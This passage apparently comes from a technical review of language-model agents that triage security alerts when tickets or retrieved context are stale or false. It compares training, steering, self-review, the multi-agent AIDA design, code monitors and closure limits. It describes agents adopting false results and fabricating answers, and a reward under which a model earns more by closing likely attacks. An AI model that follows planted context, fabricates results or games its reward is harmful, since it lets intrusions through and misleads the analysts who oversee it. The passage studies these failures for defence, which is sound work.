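Ordinary software would fill in the age and scope fields by comparing the ticket with the log. The model would then read "approval ended 22 days before the transfer" instead of finding two dates and subtracting them, which would make an implicit conflict explicit. Supplying only the raw dates may not be enough, since models often got the temporal conflicts in ContextConflict wrong despite the timestamps.

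The source field matters most for text that an intruder could have written. A job named "approved backup migration" is as recent as the transfer and describes exactly that transfer, so its age and scope would raise no suspicion. Only a note that the name came from whoever ran the job would show that it is weak evidence of approval.

The evidence that such fields help in triage is indirect. Yang and colleagues tested labels only on web searches, and their labels did not include age or scope. ALERT-BENCH and Canale's simulation tested triage, but neither included change tickets that could be labeled.

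### Training the model

Yang and colleagues also trained three open models on search tasks. One method had the model imitate successful runs with correct results, and a variant added runs in which a model resisted a false one. Another used pairs of responses to the same false result and rewarded the one that resisted it. The last was reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers whether the results were true or false. The table shows the change in adoption, then the change in accuracy with correct results, in percentage points:

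| Training | Qwen3-30B | gpt-oss-20b | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | −1.2 / −1.2 | +12.1 / −11.0 | −6.1 / −7.2 |
| Imitation with resistance | −4.5 / −2.2 | +9.7 / −8.9 | +4.4 / −3.6 |
| Preference pairs | −4.8 / −1.7 | −1.4 / −0.7 | −1.1 / −0.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | −2.5 / −0.7 | +2.4 / +0.2 | +0.8 / 0.0 |

Only training on preference pairs reduced adoption in all three models, and only Qwen's reduction was clearly more than chance. The training sets were small, with at most 258 runs to imitate and 327 pairs. Qwen generated the examples for all three models, which may be why imitation harmed gpt-oss-20b so much. Larger sets made for each model could work better.

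Canale trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on triage itself and tested it on types of attack it had not seen. After one pass through labeled examples, the model wrongly closed 36% of the alerts from these attacks. A second pass lowered the rate to 13%. When Canale instead followed the first pass with reinforcement learning, the rate rose in all six runs, to between 43% and 86%.

The reward may explain this. The model earned 1 point for closing a false alarm and lost 1 for closing an attack. It earned half a point for sending an attack to review and nothing for sending a false alarm. For an alert with attack probability p, closing earns an average of 1 − 2p and review earns 0.5p, so closing earns more whenever p is below 40%. That is far above the 9% threshold used earlier for the backup alert, so a model trained on this reward would earn more by closing that alert at a 35% probability of attack.

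Canale treats this as a hypothesis because the trained models gave the same confidence for every answer, which provided no information about p. Multiplying the penalty for closing an attack by five would lower the break-even point to about 15%, but doing so gave mixed results in two runs. The method scores each answer relative to others for the same alert. If every answer either closes the alert or sends it to review, the size of the penalty does not affect the scores.

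### Steering, and the problem with more faithfulness

Steering changes a model's internal activations while it generates an answer, without retraining it. Yang and colleagues calculated the average difference between a model's activations after an altered result from the code executor and after a correct one, then added a multiple of that difference to its activations on new problems. At a quarter of full strength, Qwen3-30B adopted 45% of altered results, down from 58%, and lost no accuracy with correct ones. At full strength, it adopted 3%, but its accuracy with correct results fell from 100% to 10%. For Gemma 4 31B, quarter strength lowered adoption only from 28% to 25%, and correct answers to the altered problems fell from 17% to 7%.

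Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, found a single direction in models' activations that shifts them between relying on memory and relying on context. They compared activations for a question alone, such as the capital of France, with activations for the same question after a passage naming Lyon. Pushing Llama 3.1 8B toward memory raised its share of memory-based answers from 33.7% to 56.8%, and pushing it toward context raised its share of context-based answers from 49.4% to 55.5%. When there was no conflict, pushing in either direction reduced accuracy. On questions the model had answered perfectly, accuracy fell to between 80.8% and 98.0%, depending on the dataset and direction.

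The same team tested the push toward context on deliberately false documents, counting an answer as successful if it followed them. Llama's score rose from 62% to 82%. That is a large gain on this test, but in triage the same change would make the model follow more false notes.

Training for context faithfulness can make a model trust retrieved context over the logs because it rewards statements that the supplied text supports. The model would earn full credit for writing "A change ticket approves a backup migration", even if it left out the ticket's expiry date. The training can also weaken the model's reliance on its prior knowledge, as it did when Gupta and Gupta trained models to follow false context over memory. A triage model needs some of that knowledge to recognize when a ticket is unreliable, such as the fact that approvals expire and that intruders disguise theft as routine work.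 The log is also part of the context, so the training might make the model follow the log more closely too. The net effect could therefore help or harm triage.

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing through the Conflict*, trained a detector that measures the conflict and passes the result to the model. The detector scores whether the passage is on the topic of the question, whether it is factually consistent, and whether the model could answer without it. On small open models, misleading context overrode the model's answer 29.3 percentage points less often with the detector than with prompting, and the detector increased the parameter count by only 0.3%.

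This is a much larger gain than Yang and colleagues got from training, but the method covers only conflicts between context and memory. A version for triage would have to compare the ticket with the log. It would also need different training examples, because Ye and colleagues used statements that directly contradict a fact, which an expired ticket doesn't do.

### Reviewing the verdict

Having the same agent check its own work did more harm than good in ALERT-BENCH. Tsegai and colleagues compared the verdicts before and after the review stage of two approaches:

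| Approach | Wrong verdicts repaired | Correct verdicts broken |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | 16 | 79 |
| Chain-of-Verification | 25 | 132 |

Self-Refine mostly turned closures into escalations, which raised false alarms from 8 to 65 without catching more attacks overall. In 74 of its 95 reversals, the agent retrieved no new record and only reinterpreted what it already had. Chain-of-Verification, in which the agent writes and answers its own checking questions, also added false alarms and reduced the number of attack alerts caught from 121 to 67.

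Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, which gives investigation, challenge and judgment to separate agents. All of them work from a shared record that they can add to but not overwrite. One of their examples is an alert about a successful login to a mail server, which AIDA handled in one round:

1. The Strategist decided what to search for, and the Executor, which is ordinary software, ran the searches. They found seven logins to one account from one internal address within three minutes.
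2. The Strategist committed to a verdict. It called the alert an attack, with 95% confidence, because the logins were too close together for a person.
3. The Adversary received the verdict and the evidence but not the Strategist's private reasoning. It objected that there were no failed logins and none from outside the network, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same.
4. The Judge weighed both against the record and closed the alert, which was in fact benign.

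The Judge escalates an alert only if there is concrete evidence of malicious activity. Closing an alert requires positive evidence of a benign cause or an investigation complete enough to justify closing. An empty search counts as an open question unless it helps establish a benign explanation. If something important is missing, the Judge can start another round of searches, up to three rounds in all.

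In the main test of 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed 7 of the 225 that came from attacks (3.1%), while Direct-Prompt, the best earlier approach, missed 91 (40.4%). AIDA escalated 18.4% of all alerts, and a perfect system would have escalated 18.0%. AIDA's scores imply 12 false alarms, compared with one for Direct-Prompt. With GPT-4.1, AIDA cost about 11 cents per alert, roughly seven times as much as Direct-Prompt.

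The challenge and judgment don't explain the drop in missed attacks. The Judge overruled the Strategist on 31 alerts, and every time it closed a benign alert that the Strategist wanted to escalate. It never rescued an attack that the Strategist wanted to close. Removing roles on a subset of 300 alerts, 54 of them from attacks, gave a similar picture (the counts follow from the published scores):

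| Roles | Attacks missed | False alarms | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist only | 4 | 5 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary | 3 | 9 | 14,589 |
| Strategist and Judge | 2 | 4 | 15,383 |
| All three | 4 | 1 | 36,988 |

The Strategist alone missed as few attacks as the full system and used less than a fifth of the tokens, so most of the improvement seems to come from how the Strategist investigates. In the main test, 10 of AIDA's 225 attack investigations ran into an empty search, compared with 97 to 208 for the earlier approaches. AIDA also made about twice as many tool calls before closing an alert as before escalating one. The Judge mainly reduced false alarms. If a missed attack is counted as ten times as bad as a false alarm, the version without the Adversary did best, but it missed only two fewer attacks than the full system, which could be chance.

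The main test also favors AIDA, because nearly all the attack alerts came from two web-server rules that gave no false alarms, and the researchers had adjusted the agents' instructions on 170 other alerts from the same scenario. A second scenario, with password cracking, data theft and other attacks, is better evidence that the method works elsewhere. AIDA missed one of about 20 attack alerts there. The Strategist had searched for a web address that appeared only once in a long scan, so it found just the original alert, and all three agents treated that as enough evidence.

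The choice of model also affected the results. Qwen3.5 9B, a small open model, matched GPT-4.1 on the 300 alerts, but Llama 3.1 8B caught only 5 of the 54 attacks.

Nobody has shown how AIDA would handle the backup ticket. The Judge requires positive evidence of a benign cause to close an alert, and it could accept an expired approval as that evidence. The Adversary might point out the dates and the destination, since it would have both the ticket and the log. But in the main test it raised no strong objection to any closure, including the seven that were wrong.

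### Checks and limits outside the model

Kaynar and colleagues added a monitor that combines code with a second, stronger language model. Before an agent submits its answer, the code checks whether any of the answer's main values appear in the tools' output and recalculates sums and averages from the rows the agent retrieved. If a check fails, the agent gets a correction and one chance to revise. The second model checks for problems such as endless retries, and for answers to a different question from the one asked.

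With the full monitor, fabricated answers fell from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs with a fault, and correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. Without the second model's check of the final answer, fabrication fell only to 13.4%. The checks in code replaced an early version that used a language model to judge whether an answer was made up. That version rejected 39 correct answers along with 46 wrong ones. The improvement required about six extra model calls per run.

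The monitor helped least with truncated data, the fault that most resembles misleading enrichment. Fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%, and the version without the final model check did not reduce it at all. A total calculated from half the rows can pass the monitor because it agrees with the rows the agent received. The explanation for closing the backup alert would pass for the same reason.

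A more useful check would compare the sources with each other. If the agent cites a ticket as its reason for closing an alert, code could test whether the event falls within the approved window and whether the destinations match. If either test failed, the alert would go to an analyst. The backup alert would fail both tests. This check would need structured tickets, and it couldn't judge a free-text note such as "routine maintenance on this server".

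Canale's limit on closures is simpler and does not use the model's reasoning. The model may close an alert only if its own confidence is at least 0.9 and the detection software's risk score is below 0.9. With this limit, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite lost 11 of 39 detected attacks in the main triage test, down from 17.

A complete pipeline did much better. It sent rare, severe signals and high-risk alerts straight to analysts, and it used better-tuned detection software that linked related accounts and machines. Gemini 4 triaged the rest:

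| | Three original worlds | Three fresh worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks detected | 127 | 128 |
| Attacks whose fate depended on the model | 25 | 23 |
| Of those, lost | 0 | 4 |
| False alarms per day | 5.8 | 5.8 |

On the original worlds, 80% of the detected attacks reached analysts whatever the model decided. The model still cut false alarms by two-thirds, from 17.8 a day. None of the 25 attacks on those worlds was lost, but that result is consistent with a true loss rate as high as 13%, so the four losses on fresh worlds are not very surprising. Across all six worlds, the loss rate was 8%, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 20%.

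Gemini 4 still made mistakes in this pipeline. On the original worlds, it closed 109 alerts that showed part of an attack, but each of those attacks had raised another alert that stayed open. Much of the protection therefore came from the detection software. On one world, the same model kept 37% of all attacks with simpler software and 67% with the better version, with the same number of false alarms. An attack that raises only one alert, as the backup transfer might, would not have this protection.

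A limit based on risk works better against stale context than one based on the model's confidence, provided the risk score comes from the logs alone. A reassuring ticket can raise the model's confidence but can't lower that score. A confidence limit also fails completely for a model that always reports 0.9, as Canale's small trained models did. One of them missed 15 of the 25 attacks left to it.

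The pipeline's rules detected only 14 of 81 attacks of types that Canale had kept out of the tuning, and limits on triage cannot recover attacks that raised no alert.

### Whether distrust brings back the false alarms

The main objection to all these remedies is that context is there to explain harmless alerts, so a model that doubts it will send those alerts back to analysts. This happened with Self-Refine, which raised 57 more false alarms and caught no more attacks. Distrusting all context can also make a model miss attacks, as flash-lite did more often when Canale removed the identity tables.

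The limits on closing alerts kept more attacks from being dismissed but added false alarms. In Canale's main test, they kept six more attacks and added 4.6 false alarms a day, or about one for each attack kept. That ratio is low only because the simulated company suffers dozens of attacks a day. If its detection software caught one real attack a month, the same policy would keep one more about every six and a half months and add roughly 900 false alarms in that time. At 13 minutes each, the average for the tickets that researchers handled by hand at the university SOC, those alarms would take nearly 200 hours of work. Many companies would accept that much work to stop an intrusion.

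AIDA also escalated 1.2% of benign alerts. In a SOC that receives 24,000 alerts a day, that would come to about 280 false alarms daily, compared with about 23 for Direct-Prompt. The actual numbers would depend on the mix of alerts, but even a rate that is negligible in a benchmark can produce enough false alarms to take up an analyst's whole day.

Checking a ticket against the log should add fewer false alarms than distrusting tickets in general. In the earlier calculation, the alert still closes if the note certainly applies, so the extra false alarms would come from harmless work with inaccurate tickets, such as a migration that slipped by three weeks. If tickets accounted for 500 closures a week and 20% of them didn't match the logs, analysts would get 100 more alerts a week. They could settle many of these by asking the ticket's owner, and updating the ticket would keep the next night's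 backup from triggering the same alert.
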